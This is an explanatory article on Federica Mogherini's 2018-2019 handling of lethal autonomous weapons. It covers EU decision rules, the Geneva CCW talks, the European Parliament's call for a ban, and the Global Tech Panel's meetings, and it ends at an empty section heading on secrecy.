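# Federica Mogherini on autonomous weapons: her statements to the European Parliament and the Global Tech Panel

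## Who could decide the EU's position on autonomous weapons in 2018?

Federica Mogherini, an Italian politician, was the European Union's High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy from 2014 to 2019. In September 2018 the European Parliament demanded an international ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and urged her to work towards one. She could not commit the EU to a ban, because that power lay with the governments of the 28 member states. Their ministers acted together in the Council of the EU, where any one government could block a foreign policy position. In 2018 the governments agreed that humans should keep control over the use of lethal force, but disagreed about whether this called for a new treaty.

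### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The pilot of a missile-carrying drone usually sits at a ground station, watches video from the drone's camera, judges that a particular vehicle is a lawful target, and fires. Software may keep the aircraft level and steer it along a route, but a person selects the target and attacks it, which are known as the critical functions of a weapon. Software performs both functions if a commander instead sends a drone to patrol a stretch of land for two hours and attack anything its sensors classify as an enemy tank. When the sensors register a match, the drone fires at a vehicle that no person has looked at.

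The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) defined lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as weapon systems without meaningful human control over their critical functions. According to the European Science-Media Hub's account of Parliament's position (2019), the term excluded remotely operated and merely automated systems.

Governments drew the boundary elsewhere. *Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck, 2018) collects what European states told the UN talks in Geneva that year, and whether the patrolling drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on which state's definition one applies. The Netherlands defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after a human decides to deploy it, selects and engages targets matching preset criteria, and that nobody can stop once the attack is under way. A patrolling drone without a recall function meets this definition. France required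 total autonomy, with no human supervision after activation, no place in a chain of command, and the ability to replace the rules that humans had given the system. The drone falls well short of that definition, and France could consistently say that LAWS did not yet exist.

A ban on LAWS in the French sense would therefore have required armies to give up little, while a ban based on a broad definition might have covered weapons already in service. Swedish diplomats pointed out in Geneva that some existing weapons, such as the RBS15 anti-ship missile, do not remain under human control at all times, and they objected to definitions that put such weapons "in the same basket as 'Terminators'".

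The meaning of "meaningful human control" was just as unsettled. Kayser and Beck asked whether it requires continuous control in real time, or whether a human decision to deploy the weapon is enough. In the example, the commander chose the area, the hours and the type of target. That could be enough for the Netherlands, which held that several people share control across the whole targeting process and that they may specify a type of target instead of a particular one. Parliament wanted control over the critical functions "including during deployment", which suggests that the commander's choices would not be enough. Two governments could therefore both endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about whether the patrolling drone met that standard.

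### What the High Representative could do alone

Under Article 18 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the High Representative conducts the EU's foreign and security policy "as mandated by the Council". She contributes proposals, chairs the meetings of foreign ministers and is a Vice-President of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Mogherini could therefore make speeches, put a draft position to the ministers and talk to foreign governments without needing permission. She could also seek outside advice, as she did in 2018 through the Global Tech Panel, an informal forum of technology leaders. Her role included speaking for the EU in international organisations, but there she could only express a position the EU already had.

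Adopting an EU position required unanimity in the Council. The treaty allows majority votes in a few cases, mostly to carry out something the states have already agreed. Even then, a government can prevent a vote by objecting for "vital and stated reasons of national policy" under Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*. The High Representative then looks for a compromise, and if she fails, the ministers may refer the question to the heads of state and government, who must also decide unanimously. Military and defence matters can never be decided by majority vote, according to Geiger's legal commentary *European Union Treaties*, although a state may abstain and let the others proceed. Whether arms control is a defence matter is debatable, but it made no practical difference here because the EU had no earlier common position on autonomous weapons for a majority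 to carry out.

Governments had reason to be careful about giving their consent. *Mapping the Current Legal Basis and Governance Structures of the EU's CFSP*, an academic paper on the common foreign and security policy, treats the unanimity rule as a sign of how closely the states guard their powers in this field. It also points out that the Council's foreign policy decisions are binding, which people often overlook. If a government that saw no need for new law had agreed to a common position in favour of a ban, its own diplomats would have been bound by it.

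The European External Action Service (EEAS) is the diplomatic service that assists the High Representative. It works alongside the national foreign ministries and runs the EU's delegations abroad, including the one in Geneva. It could draft, coordinate and look for wording that everyone would accept, but it had no vote either.

Parliament's position was weaker still. Under Article 14 of the *Treaty on European Union* (2007), it makes laws and sets the budget jointly with the Council, and it exercises "political control and consultation". Foreign policy involves no legislation, so Parliament was mostly left with control and consultation. Members could question Mogherini, debate with her and adopt resolutions. A resolution on foreign policy puts political pressure on the High Representative, but she has no legal duty to carry it out, however large the majority behind it. Parliament had more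 power over the budget, which mattered once the EU began to pay for defence research.

### The Geneva talks

The question of autonomous weapons came to the UN through its human rights bodies. *Is it time for an EU common position on LAWS?*, by Costas Trascasas, recounts that Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called in April 2013 for a moratorium on testing, producing and using the weapons. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, thought the matter belonged with the disarmament diplomats and pressed governments to move it there. Sixteen countries backed taking it up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols.

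The CCW states held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, and then set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations", which fell short of negotiating a treaty. The convention had run out of money, so only one of the GGE's two planned meetings in 2017 took place. In 2018 it met for a week in April and another in August.

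According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the group works and adopts its report by consensus. A few states can therefore hold up all the others. Kayser and Beck identified such a group in August 2018: Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which thought it too early for any concrete measure. The participants could all accept a list of ten possible guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The report also lists four options for what to do next, without choosing between them: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, or no new legal measures.

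The EU was not a party to the convention, so even if its members were united, it had no say of its own in the consensus. The United Nations report lists it apart from the states, with the African Union and the Red Cross. Of the EU's 28 members, all but Malta took part as states, and the EU's influence depended on them saying the same thing.

### The EU's statement of November 2017

The member states did agree once on a fairly general statement, which an EU diplomat read out on behalf of the Union and all its members when the GGE first met on 13 November 2017. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2017) endorses the CCW as the right forum. It asks the group to concentrate on identifying the key characteristics of LAWS, drawing up a working definition, and making sure that states apply international law to any such weapons, in particular humanitarian law (the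 rules that govern conduct in war) and human rights law.

On the second task, the EU's statement says that states remain responsible for whatever their forces' weapons do. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of each new weapon, and the EU wanted them to share more information about how they do it. It expected everyone to reaffirm that "appropriate human controls are in place". The phrase "meaningful human control" occurs only once, in a warning that someone might remotely interfere with a future weapon and bypass that control.

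The statement also says that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist, and cautions against hampering civilian robotics research. It suggests that the talks could lead to best practices and policy guidelines, and mentions French and German proposals of this kind. It does not call for a ban or a new treaty. This was the agreed EU position when Mogherini entered the debates of 2018, but Parliament had been asking for much more since before she took office.

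### What Parliament had already demanded

On 27 February 2014 the European Parliament adopted its *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014) by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions. The resolution mainly concerned targeted killing by remotely piloted aircraft outside declared wars, but it also called on the High Representative, the Council and the national governments to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that can strike without human intervention. The High Representative at the time was Catherine Ashton, Mogherini's predecessor. PAX, the Dutch peace organisation that also published *Crunch Time*, believed the resolution was Parliament's first call for such a ban and noted that it was not binding.

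Dimitrios Kourkoulas, the Council's President-in-Office, had opened the debate the day before on Ashton's behalf (European Parliament, 2014). He began with remotely piloted aircraft and the prospect that their use would grow.

The same resolution urged the Council to adopt a common position on armed drones. A month later, EU members split when the UN Human Rights Council voted on a resolution asking states to keep their drone strikes within international law and to be open about them. Of the nine EU members with a vote, Britain and France voted against, Ireland voted in favour, and Germany, Italy, Austria, Czechia, Estonia and Romania abstained. Costas Trascasas called this the EU's "non-policy" on drones and treated it as a test case for autonomous weapons. The test case is discouraging because the UN resolution asked for far less than a ban.

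Parliament returned to the subject on 5 July 2018, this time in a recommendation to the Council for the coming UN General Assembly. The committee draft, published in June (European Parliament, 2018), asked the Council to pursue an international prohibition of weapons "that lack human control over the use of force" and to "urgently develop and adopt" a common position. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* quotes the same wording from the adopted text. The European Parliament's *Result of roll-call votes* (2018) records 390 in favour, 103 against and 110 abstentions.

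That is a much thinner majority than in 2014, but it is weak evidence of how many members supported a ban. The recommendation had dozens of points, including Security Council reform, nuclear disarmament, migration and access to abortion, so members had many other reasons to vote no or abstain. It is more significant that Parliament this time addressed the Council, the body that could adopt a common position.

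### Where the member states stood in 2018

The positions below come from Kayser and Beck and from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018). The campaign is a coalition of organisations that wants a ban, and it describes governments' positions more critically than the governments do themselves.

| State | What it supported in Geneva | Its view of a new treaty |
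|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a binding treaty, in a joint proposal with Brazil and Chile | Necessary |
| Germany | A political declaration, in a joint proposal with France | Possible later |
| France | The same declaration | Premature, and neither realistic nor desirable |
| Ireland | Open to several proposals, including the declaration | Has merit, but premature |
| Italy | The declaration, and wider use of legal weapons reviews | Existing rules can deal with the concerns |
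| Netherlands | Further discussion of a declaration, and a guide to existing law | Against negotiating one |
| United Kingdom | Legal weapons reviews and sharing of best practice | Existing law applies; too early for legal options |

A political declaration is a public commitment without legal force. The one France and Germany proposed would have affirmed that international law applies in full and that humans make the ultimate decision to use lethal force. It came closest to a common European position. Kayser and Beck counted 11 supporters among the 19 European states that spoke in 2018, including some outside the EU, such as Switzerland. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Germany saw the declaration as a step towards new law, while France saw it as the final step.

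Austria was the only EU member that considered a binding treaty the sole adequate answer. Slovenia came closest to Austria's position, suggesting that states might regulate the weapons through an additional protocol. Ten members, including Denmark and Portugal, made no statement in the 2018 meetings, and Latvia only aligned itself with the EU statement. Governments also did not always agree with their parliaments. Belgian legislators called for a prohibition, while Belgium's diplomats described the French and German plan as the most realistic way forward.

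Kayser and Beck found that European states nonetheless agreed that the CCW was the right forum, that international law applied in full, and that humans had to keep meaningful control over the use of force. Mogherini could say all of that in the EU's name, but she could not call for a ban when French, Italian, Dutch and British diplomats had argued in Geneva against new law, in some cases only weeks before she spoke to Parliament. Ruling out a treaty would have put her at odds with Austria.

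Despite the deadlock, Mogherini still had the right to propose a common position to the ministers, even if they might refuse it. It could have been a modest one, based on human control and with no mention of a treaty.

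## What did Mogherini tell Parliament, and what did Parliament ask of her?

Mogherini addressed the European Parliament on autonomous weapons on 11 September 2018. She said that humans must decide on the use of lethal force, and that governments should work out what human control requires before choosing between a treaty and something weaker. She did not offer to propose a common position. The next day Parliament asked her for one by November, and asked her to work towards a treaty banning the weapons.

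The Greens had initiated both the debate and the resolution, according to Greens/EFA (2018), the group's own account of the week. The verbatim report of the European Parliament (2018) records Mogherini's opening speech, replies from eleven members and her closing speech responding to them.

### The opening speech

Mogherini began by saying that autonomous weapons were not science fiction. She said artificial intelligence was already part of daily life and armed forces were starting to turn it into weapons. She added that drones could soon kill "with no need for a man to pull the trigger".

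Mogherini said she was not afraid of technology, and compared AI researchers to the nuclear scientists who turned against nuclear weapons after the Second World War. She said those scientists had wanted research to focus on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and that AI pioneers were now warning of dangers, with some refusing to work for the military. She argued that governments should therefore agree on common principles and boundaries for military AI, so that scientists could work freely within them.

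The comparison implies that limiting weapons protects civilian research. It arguably supports stronger measures than she asked for, since governments relied on inspections and a binding treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, to keep civilian nuclear programmes separate from military ones. Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate with AI, because software that recognises vehicles for a delivery robot can do the same for a weapon.

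Mogherini then turned to the Geneva talks, where the GGE had just agreed on its first possible guiding principles. She called them a good starting point after a number of failures, and very much in line with positions the EU had developed with the EEAS coordinating. She said the experts had stressed that all weapons must always remain under human control. The principle quoted earlier is weaker, because it requires only that humans retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and an army can hold a commander responsible for a patrolling drone that nobody is supervising.

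Later in the debate, Arne Lietz, a German Social Democrat, called the same talks a failure. He and Mogherini judged the talks by different standards. The experts had agreed on principles but, as she acknowledged, not on any regulation.

Mogherini admitted that EU member states disagreed on some issues. They all accepted that international law applied in full to autonomous weapons and that states and people remained accountable for what they did with these weapons. The EU had therefore argued at the UN that humans should always make the decisions on lethal force and always exert "sufficient control" over lethal weapon systems.

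She did not explain what would be sufficient. In both of her speeches that day, she avoided the phrase "meaningful human control", Parliament's preferred standard, and never mentioned a ban. A government that thought the patrolling drone's commander already had enough control could accept her wording without changing its policy.

She ended by saying that governments did not have all the answers, which was partly why she had set up the Global Tech Panel, and that she wanted to put the issue to the EU's defence ministers. The ministers discussed AI informally in Bucharest in January 2019 and again in Helsinki that August, according to the EEAS's *EU defence ministers discuss AI with Global Tech Panel experts*. But she had proposed asking them how to use the opportunities of the digital era while addressing its threats, a much broader question than whether to prohibit a kind of weapon.

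### How members replied

Five of the eleven members who spoke called outright for a ban, although one of them, the Italian Fabio Massimo Castaldo, would also have accepted a near-total restriction.

Ana Gomes, a Portuguese member speaking for the Socialists and Democrats, thanked Mogherini for convening the panel but said her group also wanted a binding common position that clearly prohibited the development of LAWS, in time for the November meeting of the CCW states. She named Britain and France as governments she considered reluctant. Each had an experimental combat drone, Taranis and nEUROn respectively, and she thought the EEAS should exercise political control over such projects. The EEAS had no such power over national weapons programmes, so she was asking to change the division of authority as well as the policy.

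Reinhard Bütikofer, for the Greens, also wanted a common position by November in favour of a binding ban. He argued that states probably couldn't keep the weapons to themselves if they existed. This gives even a militarily strong state a reason to want a ban, since the harm from terrorists getting the technology could outweigh any advantage the state gained over other armies.

Bogdan Zdrojewski spoke for the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament. He agreed that humans must control autonomous weapons and that the law must make clear who is responsible for their use. But he said regulation must not block work on these weapons, because blocking it would harm Europe's security. He added that a good definition of the weapons already existed. The President cut him off before he could finish his list of requirements.

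Anna Fotyga, a Polish member speaking for the European Conservatives and Reformists, doubted that a ban would work. Experts, including NATO representatives, had recently told Parliament's defence subcommittee that no Western democracy had a fully autonomous lethal weapon. She thought the danger came mainly from authoritarian regimes, which tend not to obey international law, so a ban might restrain only the countries that posed the least threat. She also warned that someone could use a ban as a tool of manipulation.

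Psaledakis (2018), who covered the debate for Reuters, reported the same worry about the EU banning the weapons while others did not. This is a strong objection to an EU-only ban, but a weaker one to a treaty with many members and some way of checking compliance. Checking would be difficult, though, because a remotely operated drone may need only new software to attack without an operator.

Neena Gill, a British Labour member, asked Mogherini the most precise questions. She asked how the Commission and the EEAS defined meaningful human control, and what type and degree of control they had in mind. She also asked how they would strengthen the precedent in disarmament law for banning weapons that lack such control, and how the EU could avoid hampering civilian research when so much of the technology had both civilian and military uses.

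### Her argument for settling the substance first

Mogherini did not give Gill a definition. She replied that everyone had more questions than answers, that the definition of LAWS was itself "not fully clear yet", and that this was why "we should define the key element of human control". She said technical work had to come first if the political decisions were to be right.

Mogherini said there was no agreement yet on regulatory measures, which could include a legally binding instrument or a political declaration. She said governments should first concentrate on what they needed to achieve, and she hoped that agreement on the forum and the instrument would follow. If they began with the forum, they "might end up with an empty instrument" that the most relevant actors did not support.

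An instrument such as a ban could be empty if governments defined the weapons so narrowly that it covered nothing anyone planned to build. France's definition comes close to this. A treaty could also be empty if the United States, Russia and the other opponents of new measures at the August talks stayed out, because it would mostly bind countries that had no plans to build the weapons.

Her reference to the forum was probably about getting around such opponents by negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. In the 1990s governments failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines within the CCW, where any state could block it, so those in favour negotiated a treaty elsewhere and signed it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join. Mogherini wanted to keep the powers that develop autonomous weapons in the negotiations.

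The argument also suited her institutional role, because she could speak for both Austria and France only by postponing the question of a treaty. She would have had reason to use it even if she had privately favoured a treaty, although this does not make the argument wrong.

Supporters of a treaty had several answers, one of which concerned the consensus rule. If governments must agree on the substance before they negotiate, a state that opposes any new law can prevent negotiations by continuing to disagree. Mogherini set no deadline for the technical work. Conn (2018), in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, quoted Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped create scientists' open letters on the weapons. Walsh complained that several years of UN talks had produced little, and said that a few nations should not be able to "hold the world hostage".

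The substance was also more settled than she suggested, at least in general terms. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that most of the 88 states at the August talks agreed that some form of human control must be kept, but not on how best to achieve it. On this view, the instrument was the main thing left to discuss. Mogherini could fairly have replied that the agreement was shallow, because states that all endorse human control may still disagree about the patrolling drone. But negotiating a treaty is one way to expose and settle such disagreements, since diplomats have little reason to be exact about a phrase that doesn't commit their governments to anything.

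Lietz argued for banning the weapons before anyone produced, exported or used them. He cited the international ban on chemical weapons as both a warning and an encouragement. Once armies have bought a weapon and planned around it, they have more to lose from a ban.

The mine treaty also weakens her point about relevant actors. By 2018, more than 160 states had joined it and given up the weapon, even though the largest military powers had not joined. It is uncertain how far this example applies to autonomous weapons, because mines were old, cheap weapons with many civilian victims, whereas the big powers expected autonomy to give them an advantage in future wars.

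Mogherini was right that a treaty built on a vague or very narrow definition would achieve little. That justifies working on definitions, but not delaying negotiations indefinitely. After seven years of work on the substance, the Geneva group had produced a draft but no treaty. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly was still welcoming progress on this "rolling text", which the group's chair kept revising. Starting with a treaty might have done no better, since the same states could have blocked it in Geneva.

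Her case would also have been stronger if she had contributed some substance herself. The EPP had put a usable definition in writing six days earlier.

### What the resolution demanded

Parliament had seven motions before it. The parliamentary procedure database Parltrack (2018) shows that six groups, including the EPP, the Socialists and the Greens, merged theirs into a joint text. Fotyga's group did not join them. Parliament adopted the joint text on 12 September by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions.

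Parliament addressed its main demands to the High Representative, the member states and the Council together:

- They should adopt a common position "as a matter of urgency", before the CCW meeting in November 2018. It should ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, including during deployment.
- They should speak with one voice in international forums, share best practices, and seek advice from experts, academics and civil society.
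- They should help to bring about "international negotiations" on a binding treaty that would prohibit LAWS, according to the passage that Kayser and Beck quote.

Parliament also stressed the importance of preventing the development and production of weapons that select and engage targets without human control. It said it was willing to exclude such weapons from EU defence funding, as it had tried to do in March 2018, and called for the EU to play a larger part in disarmament generally.

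Parliament's reasons were both ethical and practical. According to its own summary, members regarded human involvement as central to any decision to kill, and noted that badly written code or an enemy cyber-attack could make an autonomous weapon malfunction. The press release reprinted in the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Killer robot ban* (2018) names Mogherini in both the call for a common position and the call to start talks on a ban.

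Two of the original motions show where the compromise lay. The Greens' motion is *Ontwerpresolutie over autonome wapensystemen* (Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues, 2018), cited here in its Dutch version. The centre-right motion is *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018).

| | Greens' motion | Adopted resolution | Centre-right motion |
|---|---|---|---|
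| Common position | Urgently, before November | Urgently, before November | Yes, with no deadline |
| International ban | Yes | Yes, through negotiations on a binding treaty | Not requested |
| Activities to prevent | Research, development and production | Development and production | None |
| Meaning of "meaningful" control | Not defined | Not defined | The operator can change the weapon's task or stop an attack |
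| EU defence money | Restrictions as in March 2018 | Restrictions as in March 2018 | No demand |

Gahler and colleagues warned that with too many "self-imposed restrictions", Europe could lose its technological edge and give a battlefield advantage to powers that did not accept similar rules. Parliament left this warning out of the final text but kept the centre-right's statement that none of the weapons operated by EU forces were LAWS, which reassured governments that a ban would not take away equipment they already had.

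The resolution also left out the centre-right's definitions, although they were more exact than anything in the adopted text. They defined control as meaningful if the operator could change the weapon's task or end an engagement to comply with humanitarian law. They defined a weapon as autonomous only if it had been specifically designed to be able to alter its own logic, disregard its original task and change its rules of engagement. A drone that patrols for tanks and has a working recall button is under meaningful human control by these definitions, and even without the button it is not an autonomous weapon. It probably is an autonomous weapon under the adopted text, because no person selects the individual tank it attacks.

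Greens/EFA said the adopted text was based on their ideas, and a comparison of the texts largely supports this. But the vote does not clearly show how many members supported a ban. The EPP signed a demand for a ban a week after submitting a motion that did not include one. In the debate, Michael Gahler, the first signatory of that motion, endorsed Mogherini's approach and asked for a common position, but did not call for a ban. Some of the 566 members who voted for the text may have mainly wanted human control and a united European voice.

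### Did the resolution reflect her position?

Shortly after the vote, the EEAS summed up the EU position in four points: international law applies to all weapons systems; humans must make the decisions on lethal force, exert control over the weapons they use and remain accountable; the CCW is the appropriate framework; and policy measures should not hamper civilian research. The EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018) presents this as the position Mogherini had set out on 11 September and that the resolution "reflected".

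This is largely accurate on the first two points. Parliament used wording close to the EEAS's when it invoked international law and held that humans remain accountable for decisions over life and death. But it set a stricter standard for control than Mogherini, who asked only that control be "sufficient". Parliament required control over the selection and attack of individual targets while the weapon was deployed.

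Mogherini and Parliament agreed only partly on the CCW. Parliament tied its deadline for a common position to the November meeting in Geneva, but it did not specify a forum for the "international negotiations" it demanded on a treaty. That wording leaves room for a treaty outside the CCW, which Mogherini had warned against. They did not conflict on civilian research, since none of Parliament's demands restricted it.

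The EEAS summary leaves out Parliament's demands on which the two sides differed most: a treaty banning the weapons, a common position by November, and limits on defence spending. The closest the EEAS came to mentioning a ban was to say that regulation should define the "prohibited aspects" of the technology, which is more than Mogherini had said in the chamber but is very vague. *The EU and emerging technologies*, an online arms control course from Nonproliferation eLearning, describes the relationship better. It finds the EU institutions in closer agreement on autonomous weapons than on armed drones, but notes that the EU's representatives in Geneva did not want to go as far as Parliament.

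Mogherini had closed the debate by promising to take Parliament's positions into "full consideration" and predicting that she and Parliament would discuss the subject again. On 11 December 2018, less than three weeks after the Geneva meeting that Parliament had set as its deadline, she addressed the chamber on the EU's overall foreign and defence policy. In *Speech by High Representative/Vice-President Federica Mogherini at the European Parliament plenary session*, Mogherini (2018) did not mention autonomous weapons, and mentioned artificial intelligence only once, listing it with climate change and crisis management as part of what security now involved. She defended the EU's growing investment in military capabilities as compatible with disarmament and with preventing new arms races, and included drones among the capabilities that member states would develop together.

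## What was the Global Tech Panel, and what did it do about autonomous weapons?

The Global Tech Panel was an informal group of 14 people, most of them from business, whom Mogherini brought together in 2018 to advise her privately on technology and foreign policy. Its members discussed autonomous weapons repeatedly until she left office, including once with the EU's defence ministers. By 2021, neither they nor the EEAS had published any recommendation on the weapons. The panel's most visible result was a project for technology entrepreneurs in Tunisia.

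### Purpose and members

Mogherini created the panel in April 2018 to get diplomats and technology leaders to work together, according to *Global Tech Panel*, a web page of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. She explained her plans more fully in her 25 May invitation to the members, one of four letters that the EEAS later released in part as an annex to its *Complaint 1959/2018/MIG* (2019).

She proposed three areas of work: security threats from digital technology, technology for development (especially in Africa), and projects that could help people quickly, such as Syrian refugees who needed to learn Turkish. Autonomous weapons fell in the first area. She wrote that technology leaders, including some on the panel, had identified challenges with these weapons, and that the members should consider those challenges while exploring the benefits of AI. She wanted practical suggestions that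 she could pass on to senior policymakers around the world, not "yet another policy paper".

In remarks that the EEAS published, Mogherini said that people from technology companies and think tanks had the expertise to understand what AI meant for defence, but that they needed governments to bring their contribution into the global debate and to help shape rules.

The table lists the members' posts in September 2018, mostly as given in the EEAS's *Global Tech Panel focuses on tech for human development and security* (2018).

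| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Large companies | Brad Smith (president of Microsoft); Nicklas Berild Lundblad (head of public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Google); Mustafa Suleyman (co-founder of the AI company DeepMind); Emery Simon (head of government relations at Spotify); Risto Siilasmaa (chairman of Nokia); Jim Hagemann Snabe (chairman of Siemens) |
| Investment and start-ups | Solina Chau (co-founder of Horizons Ventures); Oussama Ammar (co-founder of TheFamily); Cassandra Kelly (co-founder of the advisory firm Pottinger); Megan Smith (head of shift7, formerly the US government's chief technology officer) |
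| Civil society, academia and diplomacy | Joy Buolamwini (founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI); Tom Fletcher (professor at New York University Abu Dhabi, formerly British ambassador to Lebanon); Amel Karboul (head of an education fund, formerly Tunisia's tourism minister); Børge Brende (president of the World Economic Forum) |

Google effectively had two seats, because it and DeepMind had the same parent company. The EEAS's biographies describe none of the 14 members as a specialist in arms control or the law of war. Brende, a former foreign minister of Norway and former secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, perhaps came closest. Mogherini seems to have seen this gap, because she wrote in her invitation that the panel would need other partners if it took on AI and security.

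### What members had already said about the weapons

Mogherini told Parliament that the panel included some of the AI experts "who have been most vocal" on autonomous weapons, the EEAS reported. Suleyman fits this description because he and 115 other specialists, including Elon Musk, signed a letter to the UN in August 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017). The headline overstates the letter, in which the signatories asked the CCW states to find a way to protect everyone from the weapons but did not specify how. Suleyman had also signed a 2015 letter calling for an outright ban, according to ITPro's *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts write to the UN*.

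Siilasmaa and Fletcher went further than the 2017 letter. In *The double-edged sword of technology*, published in the newspaper The National on the day the panel first met, they wrote that governments should treat autonomous weapons like chemical and biological weapons and "seek similar treaties and international enforcement". This amounts to asking for a ban, because the treaties on chemical and biological weapons prohibit countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them.

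At least three of the 14 members had therefore publicly supported stronger measures than Mogherini was willing to request, and their views were closer to Parliament's than to hers. It is not clear whether they argued for a treaty at the meetings, or how the other members would have responded.

### The meetings in 2018

The panel first met on 6 June 2018, for three hours at the EEAS's headquarters in Brussels. In the released part of her follow-up letter, dated 26 June, Mogherini listed AI and lethal autonomous weapons among the subjects to start with. She said she was ready to take the members' recommendations forward in the EU, the UN and the G20. She also suggested meeting in Geneva to discuss the weapons in detail, and in Tunis to discuss education. Members later went to Tunis, but the EEAS lists no meeting in Geneva.

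The second meeting was in New York on 25 September, during the opening of the UN General Assembly. In the invitation, Mogherini had proposed a "first full discussion" of jobs and skills in North Africa and an update on autonomous weapons. The members agreed to launch a pilot project in Tunisia that would link technology leaders, educators and governments. According to the EEAS, they also agreed to continue reflecting on autonomous weapons. Several members reported that the world's leading AI experts welcomed public leadership on the issue and were even looking for it.

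Mogherini wrote to the members again in October. She was pleased with the progress towards concrete results and wanted them to move forward "with the same intensity" on AI and autonomous weapons. The issue had gained political momentum, she wrote, because the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had raised it in the General Assembly, the experts in Geneva had agreed on possible guiding principles, and the European Parliament had passed its first resolution on the weapons. The released text does not mention that Parliament had asked for a ban.

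The October letter contains the most specific request about autonomous weapons in the released text. Mogherini asked the panel's members to help shape the international security section of an AI strategy that EU leaders were due to adopt in December. She also repeated the argument she had made to Parliament about boundaries for AI, so the panel does not seem to have changed her position by then.

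### The meetings in 2019

The panel spent more time on autonomous weapons in 2019, although there is little public record of what it discussed. It met at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle on 9 March. The EEAS's *Global Tech Panel meeting at Microsoft HQ, Seattle, 9 March 2019* (2019) consists of photographs, and we know only from a later EEAS report that the members discussed the weapons there.

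On 2 April the Global Tech Panel met the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation at Nokia's headquarters in Espoo, near Helsinki. Guterres had set up the UN panel in July 2018 to propose ways of strengthening international cooperation on digital technology. According to the EEAS's *Global Tech Panel and UN experts join forces to address digital challenges* (2019), the two groups discussed global governance, preparing societies for AI, and using technology to meet the UN's development goals. Neither that report nor the host's announcement, the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Joint Meeting of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, mentions weapons. But the EEAS later listed Espoo among the places where the Global Tech Panel had discussed them that year, so its members may have done so outside the joint meeting.

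They returned to Finland on 28 August, when Siilasmaa hosted a discussion on AI and autonomous weapons. That evening they had dinner with the EU's defence ministers and representatives of NATO and the UN. This was probably the panel's best opportunity to influence policy, because any common position depended on the ministers' governments. But ministers do not take formal decisions at such informal meetings.

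According to the EEAS summary, the members told the ministers that AI was advancing very quickly, was cheap and fairly easy to obtain, and had so far reached 1 to 2% of human cognitive abilities. The EEAS did not explain how anyone could have measured that percentage. The summary includes no proposal from the members on how to regulate the weapons or what human control should involve.

Mogherini called the dinner "an experiment". Arriving for the ministers' meeting the next morning, she said that the EU could help to build a global consensus on "if, how and whether to regulate" AI in weapons (Mogherini, 2019, *Remarks by High Representative/Vice-President Federica Mogherini upon arrival at the Informal meeting*). At the press conference she was firmer, speaking of the need for standards and regulations and of how people could keep control "at any time and stage" of a weapon's use. This is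 a stricter standard than the "sufficient control" she had mentioned in Parliament, and closer to what Parliament wanted. It is hard to know whether the panel had influenced her or she was just speaking more loosely.

The last meeting under Mogherini, in New York on 23 September 2019, was this time mainly about autonomous weapons. The EEAS's *EU pushes for global cooperation on lethal autonomous weapons* calls them a "top priority file" on which the EU wanted a common understanding of a global legal and ethical framework. It does not describe any framework that the members proposed. Three days later Mogherini announced that the EU had joined the Alliance for Multilateralism, a Franco-German initiative that was also working on autonomous weapons. She said the panel could make important contributions to the alliance.

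### The Tunisia project and the last known meeting

The panel's work on Tunisia produced more visible results. From 5 to 7 December 2019, just after Mogherini left office, panel members led a mentoring event in Tunis for more than 150 technology entrepreneurs, according to the EEAS's *Global Tech Panel Tunis Mentoring Event* (2019). The members and other mentors agreed to stay available afterwards, and Kelly and the president of Tunisian Startups began turning a breakfast for women entrepreneurs into an online network.

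Mentoring entrepreneurs was a much easier task, because business leaders can do it without much help from governments, whereas rules on weapons need the consent of states that disagree. But the panel did not need anyone's consent to publish a proposal, such as a definition of meaningful human control that engineers could apply.

Josep Borrell, Mogherini's successor, convened the panel by video on 18 February 2021. The members discussed how to deal with the opportunities and risks facing the world as it emerged from the pandemic. They planned to look next at the recovery, education, health and digital projects with African partners, according to Agence Europe's *Mr Borrell convenes Global Tech Panel for first time* (2021). The EEAS adds security to the list, but neither account of the plans mentions autonomous weapons.

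The EEAS counts this as the panel's sixth meeting, although its list includes only one meeting in Helsinki and treats the sessions with the UN panel and the defence ministers as separate events. Borrell was to reconvene the members "in the coming months". The EEAS's page mentions no later meeting and no decision to close the panel. This is weak evidence that the panel stopped meeting, because the EEAS may have stopped updating the page, which still describes Suleyman as a vice-president of Google, a job he left in early 2022.

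### The dispute over secrecy

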